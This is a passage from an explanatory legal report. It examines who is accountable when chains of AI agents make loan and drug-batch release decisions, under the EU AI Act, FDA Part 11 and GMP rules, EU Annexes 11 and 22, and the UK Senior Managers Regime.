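The mistake therefore begins in the part of the chain with the fewest duties. If the vendor had built transaction sorting into its own product, the sorting would have been part of one high-risk system, and the vendor would have had to test it. A company that buys the function from a supplier must still manage the risk, but it depends on what the supplier will disclose.

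### A combination assembled at runtime

Suppose nobody at the vendor or the bank chose K, and nobody had tested the three agents together before this application. Nannini and colleagues note that the triggers in Article 25 can apply at several layers at once, so each company that contributes to an assembled agent has to work out whether it has become a provider. The orchestrator cannot be a provider because it is not a legal person.

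G's position is the clearest. It brought K into its own high-risk system, so it should have had a written agreement with K, and it answers for the estimate as a provider. The orchestrator's use of G is harder to classify. If bank staff connected G's service in a way the vendor had not foreseen, the bank may have substantially modified the system and become its provider. If the bank only set a goal and the orchestrator found G on its own, it is hard to say that the bank modified anything.

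The vendor is then the best candidate. It sold a system that can find other agents, and it should have assessed that function before the sale. It could have limited the orchestrator to a fixed catalogue of sub-agents it had tested. If the vendor cannot assess every service its product may find, that is a good reason not to sell the product to banks without such a limit. No authority has had to settle the question, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

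### Whether the overseer's duty reaches G and K

If the agents were legally one system, the bank's overseer would need to be able to understand and monitor all of it, including K's sorting, which A2A does not require K's agent to reveal. If they are separate systems, the overseer's duty covers the orchestrator, and G's estimate is an input to it. Article 26(4) makes a deployer responsible for the relevance of input data only to the extent that the deployer controls the data. The bank controls the statements it sends, but not the labels K attaches to them. On either reading, nobody at the bank is likely to see K's mistake.

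G may have to assign its own overseer if it runs its system under its own authority, but that person would see a stream of estimates and know little about the applicants. K probably needs no overseer. The Act also does not require the overseers of different companies to talk to each other.

Article 14 also does not require a human to approve every refusal. Nannini and colleagues explain that whether a human must approve beforehand depends on the provider's risk assessment. Since a bank can reopen an application, a provider might reasonably decide that monitoring and later review are enough. An overseer who watched the daily refusal rate would probably notice if K's agent misfiled every salary, but one misfiled salary would not visibly change the rate.

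They also propose a more selective method, in which software uses live data to set the level of oversight for each action. For example, it would send a credit score close to the decision threshold to a human and pause only the steps that depended on that score. This would use an overseer's time sensibly, but it would probably miss the error in the worked chain. Without the salary, the estimate falls far below the threshold, so the refusal looks clear-cut. A check for contradictions would work better here, since the applicant presumably stated a salary on the form and K's categories show none.

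Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, and that reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. The refused loan has such a state, unlike the changed dose.

### Logs and the right to an explanation

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that the provider and deployer can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. F's logs should show that G's estimate arrived and that the orchestrator refused the loan, but only K's records would show that the salary was filed under one-off transfers. If K's system is not high-risk, the Act does not require K to keep such records.

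Nannini and colleagues argue that the logs of a multi-step agent should show why it chose one tool over another or abandoned a plan, and they find that the common frameworks for building agents do not produce logs that meet Article 12. They also want a record of each alert that a human received, what the person decided and why. The Act does not expressly require such a record outside biometrics, but a company without one could find it hard to prove that its oversight was effective, as Uber did with its reviewers.

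Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a deployer's decision if it is based on the output of most Annex III systems, significantly affects them, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR, as the CJEU interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, largely provides it for fully automated refusals, so Article 86 matters more when a human took a real part in the decision. If a bank took its decisions outside the scope of GDPR Article 22 by adding a conscientious reviewer, it would still have to explain what the system had contributed.

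The applicant can demand this explanation only from the bank, which has the same difficulty as under the GDPR. Article 86 does not give the bank a right to obtain the missing information from G or K.

### Can an agent that drifts comply?

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues concluded that high-risk agents could not satisfy the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifted, or changed after release, in ways that could not be traced. An agent that chooses between tools in a documented catalogue raises no legal problem, because its provider foresaw and tested that behaviour. An agent that retrains itself on customers' data may undergo a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The hardest case is an agent that gradually departs from its tested behaviour without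 anyone updating it, perhaps because it accumulates memories or combines its tools in new ways.

The argument is that a provider must assess particular behaviour to show that its system meets the requirements. If that behaviour can change without leaving a trace, the provider cannot tell whether the agent is still the one it assessed. It therefore cannot show that the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale are still met, and is not allowed to put the agent on the market.

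This is persuasive but narrower than it may seem, because it applies only to changes in behaviour that are "untraceable". The paper describes a minimum remedy, in which the provider would save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passed a threshold. Compliance would be much easier for an agent with a fixed set of tools and no memory between sessions.

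The paper also argues that an agent can take too many possible sequences of actions for anyone to test them all. If it can use k tools in each of n steps, there are up to kⁿ sequences, so ten tools and six steps give up to a million. This alone does not make compliance impossible, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and, as the paper accepts, the draft standards do not demand identical behaviour every time. The inability to detect change is a more serious obstacle to compliance.

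In an agent chain, the vendor's saved versions also don't capture changes to agents outside its product. If K updates its agent, the orchestrator may start refusing different people even though the vendor's saved versions are identical. Only a comparison of the decisions, or a notice from K, would reveal the difference.

Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that the Act regulates separate models and systems whose risks a provider can identify in advance, while an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. The same problem affects the fundamental rights assessment that a bank must complete before it uses a credit system. The bank carries out this assessment once or periodically, and it could hardly cover K if nobody yet knew that K would be involved.

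The two papers differ over what to do. Nannini and colleagues complain that earlier legal scholarship described such tensions without engaging with the technical standards that companies will have to use. They offer providers a sequence of twelve compliance steps, based on a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that companies can manage these risks with the information they receive from one another. They want the EU's AI Office or another central body to pool what companies already report, and they also look to contract, tort and financial law. The inventory is the more useful proposal for a vendor that offers a closed set of sub-agents, but it cannot account for a supplier that the agent finds later. In that case, the doubts of Gardhouse and colleagues seem justified.

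### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but amendments to the Act postponed them. Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and they entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The EU justified the changes partly by delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national systems for assessing conformity.

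Nannini and colleagues described the bar on untraceable agents as current law, but they wrote before the amendments were final. Because of the delay, a bank that runs such an agent today does not breach the high-risk rules. Article 111 also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installed its orchestrator in 2027 might therefore operate it for years without an assigned overseer, and it is unclear whether gradual drift would count as a design change.

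National authorities will do much of the supervision. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists financial institutions among the exceptions where national authorities remain competent.

There is still little guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues quote the AI Office describing its thinking about them as "only preliminary". The draft guidelines of May 2026 help to classify general-purpose systems, but classifying a system does not determine who is the provider of a combination of agents. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is in preparation, and both papers give the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the standards on high-risk systems. Once the EU publishes a reference to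 such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

Nannini and colleagues expect the standards to leave gaps where agents delegate to one another or find new tools while running. They also found no published, validated measure of how well people oversee several agents at once, so a standard could require effective oversight of a chain of agents before anyone knows how to test for it.

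## FDA electronic records rules: the person who signs

Drug manufacturers had to record who did what long before they had AI agents. The EU AI Act seems not to require anyone to oversee a system that releases medicines, but US law requires manufacturers to identify the people who check the work on each batch. It also requires that their quality staff have the power to reject a batch. Many of these records must be signed, and Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts an electronic signature.

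### Why it had to bind like ink

Drug companies met the FDA in 1991 to discuss how they could give up paper records, and the agency published Part 11 six years later. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the notice that accompanied the final rule, explains why the FDA could not treat a password like a handwritten signature. An employee cannot easily lend or lose a handwritten signature, and investigators have long-established ways of detecting a forged one. But anyone who borrows a colleague's password can sign as that colleague and leave almost nothing to examine. Unlike a paper record, which is fixed, an electronic record may also be a temporary view of a database that somebody can change without trace.

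Some companies replied that they had to rely on the honesty of their staff. The FDA agreed that most people have no wish to falsify records, but it had seen people do so when falsification was easy and detection unlikely. It also feared that employees would later disown an electronic signature as less than a real one. Because the FDA "must be able to hold people to the commitments they make", each company that uses electronic signatures must send it a certification, signed by hand, that they are meant to bind like handwritten ones.

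One comment on the draft proposed letting supervisors replace a subordinate's signature with their own. The FDA called this falsification. A supervisor may overrule a subordinate, but both signatures must stay in the record.

### Tying a signature to one individual

*Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), the government's online text of the rule, defines an electronic signature in section 11.3 as a symbol or series of symbols in computer data "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual" as the legally binding equivalent of that individual's handwritten signature. The FDA changed the draft's "person", which in US food and drug law includes companies, to "individual" so that only human beings could sign and a corporate seal would not count. When someone asked whether "persons" elsewhere in the rule included devices, since computers time-stamp records automatically,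 the agency answered that it did not and that a time stamp is not a signature.

Under section 11.100, each signature belongs to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it. The company must verify the individual's identity before issuing the signature. Section 11.200 requires at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, unless the signature relies on biometrics. Someone who signs several records in one session enters all the components the first time and at least one each time after that. Signatures must "be used only by their genuine owners", and the company's controls must ensure that an impostor would need a second person's help to use one.

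A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship (section 11.50). Section 11.70 requires a link between signature and record so that nobody can copy the signature onto another record by ordinary means. Section 11.10 requires an audit trail, which is a computer-generated log of when operators create, change or delete records. Changes must not hide earlier entries. It also requires the company to adopt and follow written policies that hold each employee accountable for anything done under their signature.

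Those policies are the closest Part 11 comes to defining an accountable human, and each company writes its own. The FDA declined to specify which employees should answer for compliance with Part 11, saying only that responsibility would generally rest with whoever is responsible for a record's content. In 2003 guidance, the agency also said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and copying, but would still enforce the other rules that require companies to keep the records.

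### The rules that require the signatures

Part 11 governs the form of a record. Other regulations, which the industry calls predicate rules, determine whether the record must exist and whether anyone must sign it. For medicines, these are mainly the current good manufacturing practice rules in Part 211. The eCFR text shows that they require different people for different records.

| Record or step | People the rule requires |
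|---|---|
| Master production record, the template for every batch | One person prepares and signs it, and a second checks and signs it |
| A significant production step that people carry out | The record identifies those who perform it and those who supervise or check it |
| The same step when automated equipment carries it out | The record identifies the person who checks it |
| Laboratory test | The tester signs or initials, as does a second person who reviews the original records |
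| Release of the batch | The quality unit reviews and approves all production and control records |

eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, section 211.22 of the same rules, gives this unit the authority to approve or reject materials, finished drugs, and the procedures and specifications that affect their quality. The quality unit need not be one named individual. Part 210 defines it as any person or part of the organisation that the firm designates, so the firm decides which of its employees approve a batch. Section 211.192 also does not expressly ask for a signature on the release, although a company would struggle to prove the approval without one.

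When equipment takes over a production step, the record no longer has to identify a person who performed it, only the person who checked it. This works well for a tablet press, because a person can weigh the tablets afterwards. If an agent's comparison of laboratory results counts as such a step, the checker needs the original results as well as the agent's conclusion.

### Can the orchestrator sign?

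Suppose the quality manager at firm F has forty batches to approve in a day. She gives the orchestrator her identification code and password and tells it to sign for every batch that meets the specification. Section 11.3 appears to allow this because its definition of an electronic signature includes one that an individual has "authorized", but section 11.200 appears to forbid it because only the genuine owner may use a signature.

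The FDA's 1997 replies to comments largely resolve the conflict. Some companies wanted section 11.200 to target only "unauthorized" use of another person's signature. The FDA refused because this would suggest that people may use a colleague's signature with permission. The manager's permission therefore does not let the orchestrator use the manager's signature. The two sections also have different functions, since section 11.3 describes what an individual can adopt as the equivalent of a handwritten signature and section 11.200 limits who may then apply it.

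A manager can ask a deputy to sign for her, but the deputy must use his own signature, and the record must show that he acted on her behalf. An AI agent cannot do this because it is not an individual and cannot have its own signature. The FDA's model certification letter mentions signatures by a company's "employees, agents, or representatives", but "agents" here means humans who act for the company.

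The best remaining argument is that the orchestrator is only an instrument, like a pen, and that the manager uses it to apply her own signature. This is convincing if the software signs one record after she has decided to approve it, but much weaker if the orchestrator decides which batches pass, because she has then made no decision about the batch that bears her name. The rule for repeated signings also counts against a standing permission, since each signing needs at least one component that only she can execute. The FDA suggested requiring people to stay near the workstation throughout such a session.

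Sharing the password would also create misleading evidence. The record would show the manager's name, a time and the word "approval", and Part 11 is designed to make such a signature hard to disown. She could have to answer for a release she knew nothing about. If the orchestrator released the batch under its own system account, an inspector could at least see that nobody had signed.

### What a signature says about G and K

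Nobody signs in the worked chain. The orchestrator marks the batch as released within seconds, so F has broken section 211.192 even if the impurity is within its limit. Suppose F adds the quality manager, who reads in a summary that all results meet the specification and signs for approval. Her signature shows that she approved this batch at that time, but not that she checked how K's sub-agent read the laboratory report.

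A quality manager in 1997 had not watched every test either, but the chemists and production staff she relied on had signed or initialled their own work. Her approval therefore rested on statements by people who had been there. G and K supply a result without any such statement from a human, so the final signature may have much less support than before, even though it looks the same.

The laboratory rules limit how far this can go. Under section 211.194, the record of a test must contain the complete data, all calculations and a statement of how the results compare with the standards. F delegated that comparison to G. If F's chemists still made it, one of them would have written 0.31% beside a limit of 0.2%, and the batch would have failed before any agent saw the report. If G's agent has replaced this step, a second person must still review the original records for accuracy, and those records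 contain the correct figure. K's mistake is therefore easier to catch than the misfiled salary at the bank, because the rules require somebody at F to check the records that would reveal it.

The quality unit's duty also does not depend on who made the mistake. Section 211.22 makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting drugs that another company makes, processes, packs or holds under contract. This rule may not cover G and K, which only handle data, but F must reject a failing batch in any case. The FDA regards contractors such as testing laboratories as extensions of the manufacturer, a position it repeated in its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026). Whether K counts as a contractor is debatable, since it has no contract with F, but F could hardly use that to defend the release.

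F's own records should prove that an error occurred. If the orchestrator copied 0.031% into the batch record, the audit trail should show when and under which account, and the laboratory record would still show 0.31%. F's records may not show whether G or K misplaced the decimal point. Part 11 applies to records that FDA rules require, and K's intermediate reading may not be one of them. Unless G and K kept technical records of the delegation, F might never find out which of them made the error.

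Part 11 requires extra protection when records leave the company's control. In a "closed" system, the people responsible for the records control access to them. The FDA considers a system "open" if a third party runs it, and F must then add safeguards such as encryption where circumstances require them. These safeguards protect the laboratory report from tampering on its way to K, but K's sub-agent received an authentic report and misread it.

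Once F discovers the discrepancy, section 211.192 requires a thorough investigation, even if the batch has already shipped. The investigation must extend to other batches that may have the same problem. F would therefore need to know which other reports K's sub-agent had read, and would have to ask G to get this information from K.

### Executives who signed nothing

US law can also hold a natural person liable because of their position. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive of a misdemeanour under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if the company broke the law and the executive had the authority to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive took part in the violation or knew about it.

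The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. After the company shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, a jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. It held that the offence extends to everyone who has "a responsible share" in the unlawful transaction, and accepted that this burdens people who may otherwise be innocent.

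*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors had found rodents in a warehouse in Philadelphia and later in another in Baltimore, and the agency wrote to Park about both. He testified that he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had not done so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, since the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". Three justices dissented, arguing that a jury should have to find at least negligence.

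F's president might offer a defence similar to Park's and point out that she delegated the release to an orchestrator others had recommended, which then delegated part of the work further. This defence would probably fail because she could have required a human to compare the laboratory record with the summary, so she was not powerless, however little she knew about K. She would have a better case if F had done every required check and the error came from a forged certificate that no reasonable test could expose.

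The doctrine fits a chain of agents unusually well because it does not depend on who made the mistake or who signed. It is less useful for identifying the accountable person in advance, because several executives may have had enough authority, and a jury decides the matter only if prosecutors bring a case, which they seldom do. Still, in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg producer behind a salmonella outbreak, although the government had not shown that either knew the eggs were contaminated. The court relied on their failure to prevent the outbreak, so its decision did not extend to imprisoning people who had done everything they reasonably could.

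### What the FDA has said about AI

The FDA has not rewritten Part 11 for AI. According to Hubmayr's *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, it has instead published a discussion paper on AI in drug manufacturing in March 2023, draft guidance in January 2025, and a set of principles with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in January 2026. In the draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to assess in seven steps whether an AI model is credible for a defined use. F could apply these steps to the comparison of laboratory results with limits. This would give F evidence about how reliable the model is, but F would still need a human to approve the batch.

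The FDA made its plainest statement about agents in the Purolea letter, where it told the company that an authorised human in its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent output it uses for manufacturing compliance. The letter addresses one company, but it relies on section 211.22, which applies to every drug manufacturer. Taken literally, the letter would require a human to clear every message between agents. Hubmayr's narrower interpretation, that a human must clear an output before it enters the quality system, is more workable. A human would then check G's result before it reached the batch record, though K's reading would pass to G unchecked.

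Hubmayr also argues that a supplier contract is now incomplete if it does not cover AI. A manufacturer should ask which AI the supplier uses, how its records show human review, and which changes to a model or its prompts trigger a new validation. F can ask G these questions, and should also ask which other agents G's agent may call.

### Annex 11 and Annex 22 in Europe

EU law is more precise about who releases a medicine. A manufacturer must have a qualified person, an individual with prescribed training and experience who certifies each batch before release. Annex 11 to the EU's guide on good manufacturing practice covers computerised systems. Its 2011 version allows only a qualified person to certify a batch in such a system, and requires the system to record who did so with an electronic signature. The orchestrator in the worked chain would fail this requirement.

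The EU is revising Annex 11. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the new version would strengthen controls on audit trails and electronic signatures, as well as oversight of suppliers and outside service providers. The change to oversight matters most for G and K. The Commission consulted at the same time on a new Annex 22, which would set requirements for AI in the manufacture of medicines.

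The draft of Annex 22 would cover only AI models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft never uses the word "agent", but an agent built on a large language model counts as generative. A European manufacturer could not use one to release batches without departing from the guideline. K's mistake could still happen, because the draft permits ordinary text recognition models, which can also misread a decimal point and would misread the same page the same way every time.

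Under the draft, if a company tests a model less thoroughly because a human makes the final decision, it should describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. It should also keep records of the reviews, and may need to have someone check every output. This goes further than Part 11, under which a signature can look the same whether or not the reviewer was careful.

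A reviewer who checks every output can still miss a pattern across them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing deviations. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked plausible. Only a comparison of several months of ratings, made during Bhandari's review, showed that the tool never rated anything at one site as high-risk. Its developers had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the site in question did packaging. This is a single anecdote from a consultant who sells such reviews, but the mechanism is credible. It would also apply to a sub-agent that misread one laboratory's report format.

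Drapeau proposes that companies qualify a reviewer for a particular system, version and task, and test whether that person notices specific errors, such as an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A company could easily set up a test with a misplaced decimal point, but it would have more trouble knowing when the qualification has expired. If K updates its agent without telling anyone, F's reviewer is qualified only for the old version.

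The exclusion of generative AI may be dropped. The consultation showed support for allowing it, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page on a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, lists questions the agency put to experts, including how much human oversight a company still needs if it has technical guardrails, whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of oversight and guardrails, and what happens when the manufacturer doesn't control the guardrails. F would be in that position if it relied on safeguards at G and K.

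Pharmaceutical Online reports that the draft revision of Annex 11 drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft on 4 November 2026. EMA's inspectors aimed to send the Commission a final text before the end of the year, but nobody had announced when it would take effect. Scilife, a software vendor, notes in its guide to the draft that the 2011 version applies until a revised version takes effect.

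## Financial supervision: the named senior manager

British financial regulation identifies the responsible person in advance, whereas a batch record identifies who approved a batch only after they have signed it. Before a bank decides its first loan application, its regulators hold a document naming the individual responsible for lending. These regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The individuals they approve are called senior managers, and the rules for them form the Senior Managers Regime.

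In 2013, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The FCA and PRA consulted on new rules in 2014, expecting them to make it easier to hold individuals to account, and the regime began in 2016. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a move from collective responsibility towards the individual accountability that had been lacking after the financial crisis of 2007–08. An agent chain makes a manager's claim of ignorance much more believable, since the orchestrator may have reached K without anyone at the bank knowing.

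### A name for every activity

A firm that wants approval for a senior manager must submit a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will be responsible for managing. It must submit a revised statement if those responsibilities change significantly. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that each firm must assign to one of its senior managers.

DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* notes that firms that both regulators supervise, such as banks, have extra duties under the regime. A bank must keep a responsibilities map, a single document showing its reporting lines and how it has divided responsibilities among its senior managers. It must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for each of its activities, business areas and management functions.

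It is therefore always possible to name a senior manager who answers for F's orchestrator. If no statement mentions automated lending, whoever is responsible for retail lending still answers for it. If F made nobody responsible for lending, it has broken the allocation rule, and a senior manager answers for that breach, because one of the prescribed responsibilities is the firm's compliance with the regime.

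F is more likely to have too many candidates for the accountable manager than too few. The FCA and PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this is likely to leave the focus on the chief operations function, whose holder normally runs a firm's technology. But the head of retail lending decides which applicants F wants, and the chief risk officer may answer for the models that assess them. A dedicated AI manager would give outsiders one person to ask for, but would probably have little power over lending policy. F would do better to add automated loan refusals to one existing manager's statement and make sure that manager can switch off the orchestrator.

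The government, the FCA and the PRA want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability robust, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. If firms updated their statements of responsibilities less often, the statements might fall out of date, because a bank can reconfigure its agents in an afternoon.

### What the regulator has to prove

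Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 contains the duty of responsibility. To act against a senior manager under it, the FCA must show that:

1. the person was a senior manager of the firm
2. the firm broke a regulatory requirement
3. the person was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the firm broke it
4. the person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach

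The regulator must prove all four. In 2013, Parliament enacted a rule requiring senior managers to prove that they took reasonable steps, but replaced it before it took effect. The PRA has a parallel power. Either regulator can fine a senior manager or ban them from such roles.

Under its guidance, the FCA judges a senior manager against what a competent one would have done at that time, in that role, without hindsight. It considers what the manager knew or ought to have known, how they delegated, and how they responded to warnings. This test is milder than the one John Park faced under US food and drug law, because a senior manager who could have prevented a breach is not liable if doing so would have taken more than reasonable effort.

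Senior managers must also follow conduct rules, which the regulators can enforce even if the firm has broken no rules. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulation, and a separate rule covers delegation.

### Can software be an "appropriate person"?

The delegation rule requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate a responsibility only to an "appropriate person" and oversee its discharge effectively. Under the FCA's guidance, managers should have good grounds for believing that the delegate has the competence, knowledge, skill and time for the work, then ask for reports and question those reports. The manager remains responsible for a task after delegating it.

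An AI agent is not a "person" under the FCA's Handbook, where the term covers human beings, companies and other bodies of people, as it does in British statutes generally. The guidance on delegation refers to individuals inside the firm or to outside contractors.

A manager can't be breaking the rule merely by handing part of their responsibilities to an agent, because banks have let software decide small loans for decades and regulators have not treated this as improper delegation. One could also conclude that the rule does not apply, since a manager who uses software has delegated to nobody. The manager would then still be accountable for the agents under the general rule on effective control.

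The most sensible reading is that the rule applies to the delegation from one person to another behind the software. The head of retail lending presumably asked a colleague to run the automated lending system. That colleague has to be an appropriate person, which would mean someone who knows how the orchestrator chooses other agents and has the authority to stop it. The orchestrator is the colleague's tool, and the senior manager's duty to control it comes from the general rule.

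Finn, Stringer and Nakvi observe in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. That is true, but the regime assumes that delegates have duties of their own. Almost every bank employee has to follow basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. If a loan officer carelessly misfiles a salary, both the officer and the manager may have breached a rule. K's sub-agent owes no such duty, and K's employees are outside the regime unless K is an authorised firm. The guidance also faults a manager who accepts a delegate's implausible explanation without testing it, but G's agent returned a plausible figure with no explanation.

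### The refused loan and the outsourcing rules

F remains responsible for work it gives to G. Under chapter SYSC 8 of the FCA's Handbook, a firm that outsources a critical or important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations, and its senior staff may not use outsourcing to delegate their responsibility. F must choose a capable supplier, supervise it, and have access to its data. Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* mentions SYSC 8 among the provisions relevant to AI. G's affordability estimate probably counts as outsourced work, because F would otherwise have to produce it. F might argue that it only buys information, as it would from a market data service, but that is hard to defend if the estimate decides most applications.

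K is a sub-outsourced supplier. For material arrangements, the PRA expects a bank to assess the risks of such suppliers before it signs the main contract, identify the important ones, and secure rights to access and audit them. F can do this if G always uses K. If G's agent picks K from a directory while an applicant waits, F has had no chance to assess K, and K has granted no audit rights. F's manager would then have to explain why the contract with G allowed G's agent to choose a supplier this way. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer over how he oversaw a supplier.

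G may have its own senior managers. Providing credit references is a regulated activity in the UK. If G's business falls within it, G needs FCA authorisation and comes under the regime, probably in its lighter form. K, which sorts transactions for anyone who asks, is unlikely to need authorisation.

This establishes who is responsible, but the duty of responsibility also requires a breach by the firm. Nobody has a right to a loan, and the FCA's detailed rules on affordability are mainly meant to stop banks from lending to people who cannot repay. F could have breached its duty to organise and control its affairs properly, or the Consumer Duty, an FCA standard that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including prospective ones. But one wrong refusal by a well-run system would probably breach neither. The applicant could complain to the bank and then to the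 Financial Ombudsman Service, and might win even if no senior manager did anything wrong.

### How reasonable steps would apply to a chain

Suppose K's sub-agent misfiled many salaries and the FCA decided that F's controls were inadequate. The head of retail lending was responsible for the activity, so only the fourth element is in doubt. The manager did not know about K and could not have stopped a refusal that took a few seconds, so that element depends on what they did in the months before.

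They could have limited the orchestrator to suppliers that F had assessed, and required it to compare the salary on each application form with G's result. They could also have had staff reopen the bank statements behind a random one in fifty refusals. If K's sub-agent misfiled one salary and this led to a refusal, staff would have a 2% chance of examining that case. If it misfiled 200 salaries that led to refusals, the chance that staff would examine at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A check that takes fairly little staff time can therefore expose a fault that affects many applicants, though it would probably miss an error that affects only one. This suits the regime, because isolated errors seldom put the firm in breach.

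F's map and statements of responsibilities already provide the records for the first three elements. For the fourth, the FCA would look at minutes, reports to the manager, test results and contracts. It would not need to establish whether G or K made the error. If F cannot show from its records where its estimates come from, that may itself be evidence that the manager accepted a system nobody could supervise. The regime therefore depends less on a complete technical trace than the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But the FCA must still prove that a reasonable manager would have done more, and there is little settled practice on managing chains of agents to use as a comparison.

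### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The resulting report, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework remains sound. No firm argued for changing how the regime assigns accountability. The review describes five roles a human can have alongside AI and judges how well the regime works for each. The versions of the loan decision in the table below are hypothetical.

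| Human's role | How F would decide the loan | Mills's assessment of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An officer uses AI to add up the applicant's income | Operates effectively |
| Collaborator | An officer and the AI work through the application together | Operates effectively |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a refusal and an officer decides | Operates effectively, but the officer may need to challenge the AI |
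| Approver | The AI prepares the refusal and an officer authorises it | Increasing complexity |
| Observer | The AI refuses within set limits while an officer monitors results | Pressure point |

(In the review's wording, the human becomes a "consultant" when the AI compares options and recommends one.)

The worked chain is at the observer level. Mills expects accountability there to remain clear but be harder to exercise, and meaningful human control to be difficult to prove. The review also warns that the regulator may be unable to identify a "de facto responsible party" for the outcomes of AI decisions. These statements are compatible if the first refers to the person named in the statement of responsibilities and the second to the person who actually influenced the outcome. F's head of retail lending is accountable on paper, but possibly nobody at F, G or K had any real influence over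 how that one salary was classified.

The Mills review describes lending through connected AI systems at a firm and its suppliers, where it becomes harder to demonstrate reasonable steps or find the source of an error. According to the review, this could become easier if future models are less opaque, or if better tools for testing them before and during use help senior managers control risks from suppliers' models. The review recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and how accountability works across interconnected systems.

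The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* tells firms that having a person "in the loop" will not be enough. Firms must specify what this person is expected to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) says that a firm that cannot clearly allocate responsibility for losses caused by a third party's agent is likely to demand human confirmation at every step of a transaction, which would remove much of the reason for using agents. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* focuses more on whether supervisors can keep pace with the technology. It cites a warning from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England that regulators must keep asking whether rules written without a particular technology in mind are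 still sufficient.

Mills also defends personal accountability as a restraint on firms that race to adopt AI. A company may treat fines as a cost of growth, but a manager who could lose their career is less likely to see them that way. This is plausible, provided managers believe the regulator could prove a case against them. But if they cannot tell what would count as reasonable, they may refuse useful systems or approve them and hope for the best.

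### Requests for clearer guidance

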